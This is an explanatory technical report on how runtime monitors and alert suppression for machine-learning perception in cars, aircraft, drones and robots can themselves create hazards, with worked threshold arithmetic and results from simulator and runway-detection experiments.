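# Hazards created by blocking or suppressing AI outputs in safety-critical systems

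## What it means to block an AI output, and what takes its place

Automated cars, drones and surgical robots use machine learning (software that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule) to interpret camera images and other sensor signals. Misinterpreting these signals can kill people, so engineers often put a check between the learned component and whatever acts on its output, such as the brakes, the motors or the pilot's display. When an output fails the check, the system withholds it. Designers also hold back some warnings and emergency stops because too many of them turn out to be false. Both are forms of output suppression, which means withholding, delaying or switching off an output that a system would otherwise have given or acted on.

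Suppressing an AI output usually makes a system safer, but it can also create a hazard, a condition that can lead to injury, death or serious damage. A car may fail to brake, or a pilot may lose guidance close to the ground. A factory robot that halts too often gives its operators a reason to bypass the safeguard.

A runtime monitor observes another component's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can reject the result. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes such monitors as deliberately simple devices that check whether a safety property still holds and trigger a corrective action if it does not. In one example without machine learning, a monitor keeps a mobile robot from hitting anyone by comparing its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by a laser. This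 check is not enough when the right response depends on what the obstacle is. A laser cannot tell a pedestrian from another vehicle, and a car that stopped for every obstacle would make little progress. No simple rule about raw pixels will identify a pedestrian either. The monitor therefore has to assess the learned component itself, and its assessment will sometimes be wrong.

A monitor can err in two ways. A false rejection is a false alarm that blocks a correct output. A miss is a wrong output, or more generally a dangerous condition, that raises no alert. False rejections reduce availability, the share of the time (or of the demands on it) in which a function delivers its service. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore count the correct outputs that a monitor discards as lost availability in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

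### Two cases that are easily confused

People speak of blocking an AI output in two quite different situations, and the dangers run opposite ways.

In one case, the AI component supplies an ordinary service, such as the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and a monitor rejects its output. The danger is a false rejection. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, point out that a monitor discards any output it does not accept, even one that is better than a conventional algorithm's. The monitor therefore limits what the AI can contribute.

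In the other case, the output is itself a warning or an emergency action, and a designer holds it back to cut false alarms, which are alerts that sound when the condition they signal is absent. The danger is a miss, in which the pedestrian or the mountain is there and no alert comes. Aviation has long dealt with this problem on equipment without machine learning. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to aircraft makers, separates false alerts, which come from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, from nuisance alerts, which come from a system working as designed but are inappropriate or unnecessary in the situation. A terrain alarm that sounds while a pilot flies low on purpose, in clear air, is a nuisance alert. The FAA's distinction fits learned components rather badly, because an image classifier that takes a shadow for a pedestrian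 has no broken part, yet its alarm is still wrong. It is simpler to judge the alarm by whether a pedestrian was there.

Nuisance alerts tempt people to suppress the alerts themselves. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports on pilots who turn off the voice of their terrain warning system because they fly below the height at which it starts to sound. The FAA worries that such a pilot could become unsure of their position in worsening weather and fly a working aircraft into the ground.

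Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "reducing false alarms". Reducing a monitor's false alarms means blocking fewer outputs, but designers often reduce false alarms from an emergency brake or a terrain warning by blocking more. Both kinds of system can be part of the same machine. If a monitor in a car rejects the detection of a real pedestrian because the shape flickers from one video frame to the next, the error is a false rejection by the monitor and a miss by the car as a whole.

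In either case, suppression takes one of four forms:

- Rejection of a single output: a monitor discards the runway position from one camera image and lets the next one through.
- Delay until the output is confirmed: an automated car waits for a second look before it brakes, as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did for one second.
- Inhibition under set conditions: a cockpit mutes certain alerts during take-off.
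- Permanent disabling: a plant manager disconnects a camera-based person detector that has stopped the line too often.

The FAA covers inhibition in more detail than the other forms. It recommends inhibiting alerts that could cause a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting them to respond, alerts that give the crew nothing they need, and strings of knock-on alerts that a single message can replace ("engine shutdown" instead of separate messages about the generator, the hydraulic pump and the bleed air). Pilots may inhibit an alert manually when the system cannot recognise what they are doing, but the cockpit must then show unmistakably that they have inhibited it. The manufacturer must document analyses and tests showing that delaying or inhibiting alerts does not harm safety. The underlying regulation, as reproduced in FAA (2022), also requires a way to silence an alert that is caused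 by a fault in the alerting function and interferes with flying the aircraft. The 2010 guidance adds that pilots must not be able to operate this control by accident or out of habit.

### What a monitor can check

Dario and colleagues sort monitors for learned components into three kinds by what they examine, and build one of each for a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft on approach.

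The simplest check is whether conditions lie within the design limits, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the runway detector, these limits include clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position inside a cone that extends from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, with a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and no more than 10 degrees of bank. The monitor takes position and attitude from other sensors and rejects any image taken outside the cone before it reaches the network. Monitors of this kind consist mostly of explicit rules, which makes it possible to verify and certify them, but they can be no more reliable than the sensors they use. In this experiment the monitor checked only the cone, because the dataset did not record the weather.

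Another kind tests whether the input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the picture is) and amount of edges. They worked out how each property was distributed over the training images and flagged any new image with an extreme value for at least one property, for instance in the most extreme 1 percent. Resemblance to the training data is only a rough guide to correctness, because a network may work well on an image unlike anything it trained on and fail on one that looks ordinary.

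The remaining kind of monitor examines the model itself, either its internal states or its outputs. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output whenever it found a runway correctly, and enclosed those values in a set of numerical boxes. Their monitor treats a new detection as suspect if its values fall outside the boxes. Other monitors of this kind reject outputs with a low confidence score, measure how far several networks disagree, or look for objects that appear and vanish between frames. This approach comes closest to checking whether the answer is wrong. But the network has to run first, and whatever disturbs the network tends to disturb a monitor that reads its internal values. When Dario and colleagues ran all three kinds together, each caught errors that the others missed, but the combination also rejected more correct outputs.

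All of them are fallible, even the check on design limits. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver assistance system designed for freeways in daylight and good weather, which might need computer vision to check for fog. If the fog detector errs, so does the monitor. Its designers have to find a setting that catches essentially every departure from the limits while keeping false alarms acceptable. To estimate how well it does so, they have to assume that the test data represent the conditions outside the limits, which nobody can confirm before deployment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists more ordinary failures, including stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and alert overload.

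### What the system does instead

When the system blocks an output, something else has to happen instead. Researchers have studied this fallback far less than they have studied detection. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for machine learning don't address what happens after the monitor raises a flag.

Some fallbacks keep the service going. The system can switch to a simpler controller that does not use the doubtful component, or clean the input, by removing haze, water drops or sensor noise from an image, and run the model again. It can turn to a backup sensor, or to a more accurate one that is too slow or uses too much power to run constantly. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest giving a coarser answer, such as "vehicle" when the model cannot decide between a car and a truck. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for automated vehicles, fuses the outputs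 of several perception models. It leaves inconsistent outputs out of the fusion, and switches to a deterministic perception path if the scene contains objects foreign to the training data. The National Academies recommend that when a car cannot identify an object at 100 metres, it should slow down, move closer and look again.

Other fallbacks stop the machine or hand control to a person. According to Ferreira and colleagues, these are the default for complex machines that rely on vision, because it is so hard to design a simple controller for them that needs no machine learning. But a handover can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be wrong on a highway. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that cars at Level 4 and above on the industry's automation scale cannot hand over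 control, since they operate without a human to fall back on. They describe branching planners that prepare for this. When another car might cut in, a branching planner keeps to a course from which it can respond safely whether or not that happens, while an ordinary planner carries on until the car cuts in and then makes a conservative stop.

The last possibility is that nothing replaces the blocked output and the rest of the system carries on, as happens when a designer suppresses a warning without providing a substitute.

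### A robot arm and an aircraft on approach

How well a fallback works depends on the state it leads to. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without unacceptable risk. Winther and Fredriksen give the example of railway signalling systems that set the signals to "stop" when they detect any of a number of failures. A robot arm on a factory floor usually has a safe state as well. If a learned component reports where the next part lies on the belt and a monitor rejects the report, the arm halts and the factory loses a few seconds of production. But whether a robot has a safe state available depends on what it is doing at the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that run on learned models, gives the example of a robot carrying a mug. Its fallback is to give the mug some support, which requires a suitable surface and a feasible way of reaching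 it.

In an aircraft, the same sort of component might report where the runway lies. If a monitor rejects the report, the aircraft cannot stop. At 130 knots, a plausible approach speed for an airliner, it needs about 83 seconds to cover the 3 nautical miles from the outer end of Dario and colleagues' cone. At the inner end it has about two seconds left. A rejection far out, in clear weather and with other instruments working, is harmless, because the pilots can look out of the window, use another source of guidance or climb away and try again. The same rejection close to the ground, with a crew that has come to depend on that one output, may leave too little time for any of this. The danger therefore depends on whether a safe state is within reach, how long it takes to get there and what other guidance remains, none of which can be judged from the blocked output itself.

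Winther and Fredriksen turn this into conditions that engineers can try to prove. They consider an AI-controlled process with a monitor that can return control to the conventional logic that previously ran the process. Where no separate safety function exists, the engineers must show that the monitor will switch over before the process enters an unsafe state, that the conventional logic can then keep it out of one, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause that logic to fail. There is time to watch the AI's effect on the process and step in late only if the process changes slowly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly says that designers should specify a response and a deadline for every monitored condition, along with the threshold.

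### Why engineers block outputs all the same

The case for blocking is that learned components make errors, sometimes with high confidence, and that neither training nor testing eliminates them. Ferreira and colleagues describe a model that labels road scenes but has no category for dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. The National Academies trace other errors to gaps in the training data, human labelling mistakes, and the tendency of statistical learning to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. They also mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. They conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system has to allow for its errors.

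Testing finds many of these errors but cannot show that few enough remain. Nobody knows how to formally specify, in terms of pixels, what it means for an image to contain a car, so engineers have little prospect of proving a large vision network correct. They must rely on tests, which can cover only a fraction of the possible inputs. Winther and Fredriksen add that researchers demonstrated in 1993 that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical software, whether or not it is machine-learned.

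Designers can have safety reasons for holding back warnings, because letting every alert through can also be risky. According to the FAA, frequent false and nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the system, until they may ignore a real alert.

Winther and Fredriksen would rather avoid the dilemma by design. If an independent, conventional safety function backs up the AI, as the trip system does in a nuclear power plant, a bad or blocked output reduces reliability but leaves safety more or less unchanged. They believe this could work for collision avoidance in cars, with lidar, radar and simple rules. That is hard to reconcile with Ferreira and colleagues' point that a sensor which cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle will stop the car far too often. Simple rules may well be enough for a slow vehicle in a fenced yard. For public roads, Ferreira and colleagues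 seem to have the stronger argument, and Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option in autonomous driving, so engineers can easily end up relying on it for the safety function as well.

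## The arithmetic of false alarms and blocked outputs

The designer of a monitor or warning system must decide how much evidence should trigger an alert. The arithmetic is the same for a neural network as for a pressure switch. It explains why good detectors can produce mostly false alarms, and why a check that protects a factory robot could endanger an aircraft.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

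Signal detection theory, which dates from work on electronic signals in the 1950s, describes how a detector tells whether a condition is present when the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A clinic that diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss diseased eyes below 30 and raise false alarms for healthy eyes at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

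Changing the threshold cannot reduce both missed cases and false alarms. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer screening. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 percent, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2 percent, they find 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly flag 50 of every 100 healthy women.

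Reducing both errors requires a detector whose evidence better separates the two conditions. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists reading mammograms in their usual way found 67 percent of malignant growths at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. They then rated a checklist of visual features, and a statistical formula turned their ratings into a probability of cancer that they could consult. With this help, they could find 80 percent at the same false-alarm rate, or 67 percent at a false-alarm rate of 8 percent.

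A lower false-alarm rate is not evidence of a better detector, since the designer may only have raised the threshold and accepted more misses. Almost any detector can also reach a high detection rate if its threshold is low enough. Swets and colleagues complained in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate and left out the false-alarm rate.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

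A pilot or driver who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, and it depends on how common the danger is as well as on the detector. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of events in which the danger is present. Let d be the share of dangerous events that the detector catches, and f the share of safe events in which it raises a false alarm. True alerts then make up b × d of all events, and false alerts (1 − b) × f. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives a form of Bayes' rule:

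PPV = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 events, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are dangerous. It catches 99 percent of the dangerous events and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of the 999,900 safe ones. It therefore raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 1 percent of its 10,098 alerts are true.

This detector is fairly good, since an alert raises the probability of danger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. But safe events are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms from a small share of them far outnumber the true alerts. Catching the one danger the detector misses would hardly change the share of alerts that are true. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent, which is roughly the base rate of danger.

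*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive automated warning systems with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (PPV), because the prior probability of danger is usually very low. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this to collision warnings in cars, using conventional radar and detection algorithms. It concludes that even a system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate would give mostly false warnings, because collisions are so uncommon.

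Swets and colleagues describe a luggage scanner, considered by the FAA, that detected 95 percent of plastic explosives and gave false alarms on 5 percent of harmless bags. They cite an estimate that in standard operation it would have produced 5 million false alarms for each true one, which implies that about one bag in 95 million contains explosives. They also report that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 would be enough to keep pilots responding quickly. To reach that proportion, the detector in the worked example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.19 percent.

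These calculations treat the danger as either present or absent, which is often too simple. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that the definition of a signal often changes with context and over time, and proposes counting hits and false alarms by degree. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the FAA, gives an example. Air traffic controllers count an alarm as false if they have already dealt with the conflict between two aircraft when it sounds, but the same alarm is valid if they had not noticed the conflict. Two studies of the same equipment can therefore report quite different PPVs.

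### When blocking an output pays

A low PPV does not by itself show that an alert is useless, or that a monitor should block less. That depends on the harm on each side. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, W the harm of acting on a wrong output, and F the harm of the fallback. Assume for now that acting on a correct output does no harm. Letting the output through then has an expected harm of p × W, while blocking it has a harm of F. The system should block only when p × W is greater than F, or in other words when

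p > F / W

Suppose W, the harm from acting on a wrong output, is 100 in arbitrary units. For a robot arm that can safely stop, F, the harm from withholding the output, might be 0.1, so the arm should stop if the output has more than a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. For an aircraft near the ground that would lose its guidance, F might be 20, which raises the threshold to 20 percent. If an output has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, acting on it has an expected harm of 5 in both machines. The robot arm should stop, because the harm from stopping is only 0.1, but the aircraft should use the output, because the harm from withholding it is 20.

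This is a version of a well-known result about classification with a reject option, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers when designing a machine to recognise printed characters. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credits the standard cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper. That model assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a loss of c to a rejection, so c corresponds to F/W. The classifier should reject when the probability of its best answer is at most 1 − c. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still uses Chow's rule to define optimal rejection.

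*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two possible answers and a rejection cost of 0.2, the same as the aircraft's ratio. Suppose the answers are "runway" and "no runway". The classifier should answer "runway" if the probability of a runway is above 0.8, answer "no runway" if it is below 0.2, and reject anything in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same answer as 0.96, so a monitor does not need an exact probability for each output, as long as it puts the output on the correct side of the threshold.

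Most monitors only raise a flag, so the relevant p is the share of flagged outputs that are actually wrong. This is the monitor's PPV. Suppose a learned component is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the errors and falsely rejects 2 percent of the correct outputs. In a million outputs there are 1,000 errors, of which the monitor blocks 900, and it also blocks 19,980 correct outputs. Only 4.3 percent of its rejections are justified. That is well above the robot's threshold and well below the aircraft's. Adding up the harm gives:

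| Total harm per million outputs | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop (F = 0.1) | 100,000 | 12,088 |
| Aircraft near the ground (F = 20) | 100,000 | 427,600 |

The monitor removes 88 percent of the harm on the factory floor. In the aircraft, the same monitor more than quadruples it.

Improving the learned component can also make a useful monitor harmful. If the component became a hundred times more reliable, with one error in 100,000 outputs, the monitor would block 9 errors and about 20,000 correct outputs per million. Total harm for the robot would be about 2,100 with the monitor and 1,000 without it. Engineers who install a better model without adjusting the monitor's settings may therefore make the system less safe than the better model would be alone.

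### When the assumptions fail

The simple rule assumes that the fallback does the same harm whether the blocked output was right or wrong. Often it doesn't. Write F(right) for the harm of the fallback when the output was right, and F(wrong) for the harm when it was wrong. Blocking now has an expected harm of p × F(wrong) + (1 − p) × F(right), and it pays when

p > F(right) / (F(right) + W − F(wrong))

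If the fallback does equal harm whether the output is right or wrong, the threshold reduces to F/W. But fog that degrades a runway camera's images also hides the runway from the pilots, so the fallback may be worst when the output is wrong. With F(right) at 20 and F(wrong) at 60, the aircraft's threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. If F(wrong) reaches 100, the fallback does as much harm as acting on the wrong output, and blocking never reduces the expected harm.

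The difference matters most when the output is itself a warning or an emergency action. Suppose an automatic braking system reports a pedestrian. Acting on a false report causes a needless hard stop, with a harm of, say, 1. Suppressing a correct report may cause the car to hit someone, so F(right) might be 100. Suppressing a false report does no harm, so F(wrong) is zero. The threshold is then 100/101, and the car should brake unless the probability that there is no pedestrian is above about 99 percent.

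In the earlier example, the detector gave 101 false alerts for each true one. Responding to every alert is still worthwhile if missing a real danger is more than 101 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. That seems a modest requirement when the danger is a pedestrian in front of a car. However, the harm of each false alarm grows if frequent alarms lead people to ignore real ones.

Swets and colleagues give a general formula for the best threshold, which multiplies the odds against the danger by a ratio of costs and benefits, so no single threshold suits every setting. Their example is HIV blood tests, where the threshold is how many times more likely a test result must be in an infected person than in an uninfected one. The tests were used on groups with infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. With costs held constant, the best threshold ranged from about 3,000 for the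 least infected group to nearly 1 for the most infected, but the manufacturers used the same threshold for all of them. A collision warning tuned on a test track full of staged hazards would likewise have the wrong threshold for a quiet motorway, where hazards are rarer.

The harms also vary from one moment to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input. For the aircraft on approach, this means a low threshold several miles out and a much higher one just above the runway. W also varies. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) notes that a car is less likely to cause harm if it overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement than if it overlooks one in its path. An output can also be partly right, as when a detector finds only some of the people in an image. In such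 cases, p × W has to be replaced by the sum of each possible error's probability times its harm.

Chow's rule requires the exact value of p, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible to obtain in practice. An overconfident network does the most damage where the threshold is low. If it reports a 0.05 percent chance of error when the true chance is 1 percent, the robot carries on even though the expected harm is ten times that of stopping. The same mistake doesn't change the aircraft's decision, because both figures are far below its 20 percent threshold. Checking a threshold as low as the robot's also takes a lot of data, because engineers need roughly 3,000 independent, error-free outputs to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent.

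The harms are hard to measure too, as *MOBA* (2019) points out for classifiers in general. Franc and colleagues add that errors and rejections may be measured in different units, such as injuries and minutes of lost production. To get around this, they suggest that designers either cap the risk among accepted outputs and accept as many as possible, or fix the share of outputs to accept and minimise the risk among those. Franc and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's model, which is to accept an output if its expected harm is below some threshold and otherwise reject it. A factory that insists on accepting 95 percent of outputs has therefore implicitly set how much expected harm it will accept to avoid a stoppage, even if nobody has calculated the amount.

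That estimate can be badly wrong, because both methods measure risk only among the outputs that get through. Guerin and colleagues object that such measures cannot represent a wrong rejection that harms safety. They find a similar assumption in common tests of image classifiers, which count a missed error as a loss of safety but a false rejection only as a loss of availability. This sets the safety part of F to zero, so a monitor that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score. That assumption may be reasonable for the robot arm, but for the aircraft it leaves out the main hazard. Guerin and colleagues instead compare the safety of the whole system with and without the monitor. They call the difference Safety Gain, and it can be negative.

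### The price of waiting for confirmation

Delaying an output until further evidence confirms it can reduce false alarms, but it also delays the response to real hazards. Suppose a car's camera captures 10 frames a second, and the car brakes only after it has detected an obstacle in three consecutive frames. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car travels 4 metres in that time.

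A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If it has exactly that distance and starts braking 4 metres late, it reaches the obstacle at about 7.5 metres per second, or 27 km/h. At the same initial speed, a car would travel 20 metres during a one-second delay like the one in the Uber test car at Tempe.

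In return, the delay removes some false alarms, but how many depends on how often errors recur from frame to frame. Suppose each frame has a 1 percent chance of a false detection. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the delay would remove 99.99 percent of false alarms. But they are not independent, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian will look much the same a tenth of a second later. If a false detection has an 80 percent chance of recurring in the next frame, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64 percent. The delay then removes only about a third of false alarms, and the car still loses its 4 metres. Swets and colleagues similarly warn that counting the same information twice when combining evidence in diagnosis artificially doubles its impact.

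Confirmation can also cause misses. If the camera has an independent 90 percent chance of detecting a real pedestrian in each frame, it will detect the pedestrian in any three consecutive frames only 73 percent of the time. In the other 27 percent of cases, the count restarts after the missed frame and the car brakes even later. The delay is longest for pedestrians the camera detects only intermittently, perhaps because they are partly hidden or poorly lit.

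Waiting can prevent some unnecessary alerts even when errors are not independent. Jones observes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings, that some alerts are unnecessary because the situation changes and the hazard goes away. A short delay gives a pedestrian time to step back from the kerb, but it also leaves the driver less time to respond if the pedestrian keeps walking.

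Waiting does more harm as the distance shrinks, so requiring a fixed number of confirming frames makes little sense. At 100 metres the car has time to slow down and look again, as the National Academies recommend. At 30 metres it has almost no distance to spare, so the blocking rule favours braking on the first detection unless that detection is very probably false.

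## Tests of output monitors on images and in simulation

The calculations in the previous section assumed a monitor's error rates. Researchers measure these rates by attaching monitors to machine-learning components and running them on labelled images or in a simulator, where they can tell which outputs are wrong. A monitor can perform well when researchers score it image by image but much worse when they track what the machine does next.

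### Three measures of a monitor

In 2022, Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures that apply to any monitor of learned perception. Each output gets two scores. The safety return, S, adds up how safe the situations that follow from the output are, and the mission return, M, adds up the useful work that follows from it. The measures are differences between these scores, averaged over all the situations in a test:

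Safety Gain = average of [S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)]

Residual Hazard = average of [S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)]

Availability Cost = average of [M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)]

Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard it leaves, and Availability Cost is the useful service it takes away. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

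Researchers cannot calculate every consequence of an output on a public road, so they use simpler scores. In the simplest scheme, an image's safety return is 0 if the output is wrong and the monitor accepts it, and 1 otherwise. Its mission return is 0 if the output is correct and the monitor rejects it, and 1 otherwise. Safety Gain is the share of all images where the monitor rejected a wrong output, and Availability Cost is the share where it rejected a correct one. Safety Gain cannot be negative under this scheme, because rejecting a correct output never lowers the safety return.

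### A braking car and a landing drone

Guerin and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters. In a driving simulator, a car travelled down a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car braked whenever a neural network detected a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stopped the car if the image lost contrast, as it might in fog, or if detections were inconsistent from frame to frame, for instance because a pedestrian suddenly appeared in front of the car. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with 12 kinds of image fault, including smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels.

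| Scoring method | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors when scored image by image, and it discarded a correct output in only 6.5 percent of images. When scored by its effect on the car, it prevented half of the accidents but cut driving time by 80 percent.

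The Availability Cost rose so much because a run ended as soon as the car stopped. Each run lasted up to 220 frames. If false rejections were spread evenly at 6.5 percent of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average, and the car would then stand still for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on after a needless stop, so the 80 percent overstates the loss. The runs also had injected faults, and ordinary driving would probably trigger the monitor less often.

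The Safety Gain of 0.075 is uncertain because it represents only about four prevented accidents. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15 percent of the 53 runs, or about 8. Guerin and colleagues also assumed that the car stops instantly. A real car would take tens of metres to stop, so the monitor would prevent fewer accidents. They counted only collisions with the pedestrian as accidents, so the results exclude any harm from needless stops. On a busy road, for example, the car behind might run into the stopped car.

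If the monitor rejected a real pedestrian as a ghost, the car's fallback was to stop, which was still the right response. Guerin and colleagues also simulated a drone making an emergency landing over a city, and its fallback was worse. A network labelled each pixel of a low-resolution image as road, building, tree, person and so on, and proposed circular landing zones without roads or buildings. The monitor re-examined each zone at full resolution and rejected any in which it found a forbidden pixel. If the monitor rejected every zone, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was.

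Guerin and colleagues tested the monitor on 70 aerial photographs, each unaltered and with each of five kinds of fault, or 420 images in all. When they scored each proposed zone separately, the monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195. When they scored the place where the drone actually came down, Safety Gain fell to 0.108 and Residual Hazard was 0.212. The monitor did worse on the second score because rejecting a good zone could leave only worse ones. In some cases Safety Gain was negative, meaning the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

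The fall from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference because the two figures are on different scales. The first pair of figures adds up to 1, so 0.805 appears to be the share of dangerous zones that the monitor rejected. The second pair adds up to 0.320, which is the hazard of the drone without a monitor. On a common scale, the monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard by the first method of scoring and 34 percent by the second. The gap is still large, and the zone-by-zone score does not show it because that score ignores false rejections.

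Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern in other research, citing a study by Haq and colleagues in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. But they also describe a successful test by Cofer and colleagues, who simulated an aircraft steered along the ground by a neural network. Their monitors prevented every case in which the network would have taken the aircraft off the runway. An aircraft on the ground can reach a safe state by braking.

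### Finding the runway from the air

An aircraft on approach has no such option, so the runway detector built by Dario and colleagues is a harder test. They trained a small, fast network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all within the design limits, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the box drawn by the network and the true outline of the runway overlapped by at least 70 percent, rather than the usual 50 percent. By this standard, the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place in 20.2 percent of the test images.

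Dario and colleagues connected their three monitors in series. Before the network ran, one monitor rejected images taken from outside the approach cone, and another rejected images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was unusual compared with the training set. The last monitor compared the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections. Dario and colleagues report Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost for each monitor and each combination. The two right-hand columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

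| Monitors in use | Errors caught (% of images) | Correct outputs rejected (% of images) | Share of rejections that were justified | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | n/a | 20.2% |
| Design limits | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% | 18.1% |
| Limits + training data | 7.4 | 27.5 | 21% | 19.5% |
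| Limits + internal values | 7.4 | 20.3 | 27% | 17.6% |
| Training data + internal values | 7.1 | 20.2 | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% | 17.7% |

Outputs were wrong on 20.2 percent of images, and together the monitors caught nearly half of these errors (9.7 percent of images). They also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 percent of images, so about three in four rejections discarded a correct output. Among the outputs they accepted, the error rate was still 17.7 percent.

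If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20 percent of its rejections would be justified, since the network is wrong that often. The checks on design limits and training data did little better, at 22 and 21 percent. Only the monitor that read the network's internal values did clearly better than chance. Together, the three monitors caught errors on 9.7 percent of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2 percent. Adding the check on training data to the other two monitors caught errors on another 2.3 percent of images but discarded correct outputs on another 10.8 percent, and the outputs that were accepted were no more reliable than before.

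Under the simple blocking rule from the previous section, these figures mean that the combined monitors help only if losing the runway position does between about 18 percent and 24 percent as much harm as acting on a wrong one. If it does more harm than that, the crew would be better off with no monitor. If it does less, they would be better off without the runway detector, since even the accepted outputs are wrong too often. The monitor of internal values alone is useful over a wider range, from about 18 to 38 percent.

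The check on design limits worked as designed. About a fifth of the test images came from outside the approach cone, where the network was not guaranteed to work, and an engineer might want to reject those images even when the network is right. An aircraft flying a normal approach would also spend a much smaller share of its time outside the cone. The training-data check rejected 19 percent of the images, probably because the 79 new runways, some photographed from outside the cone, look different from the 22 in the training set. More varied training data might reduce that figure considerably.

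Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption (excess brightness, defocus, frosted blur, fog and random noise), each at three levels of severity, which gave 15 versions of the test set. The check on design limits could not detect any of the corruption because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows results for four of the versions, as percentages of images.

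| Corruption | Network wrong | Training-data check: errors caught / correct outputs rejected | Internal-values check: errors caught / correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 31.9 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 11.4 |
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 |
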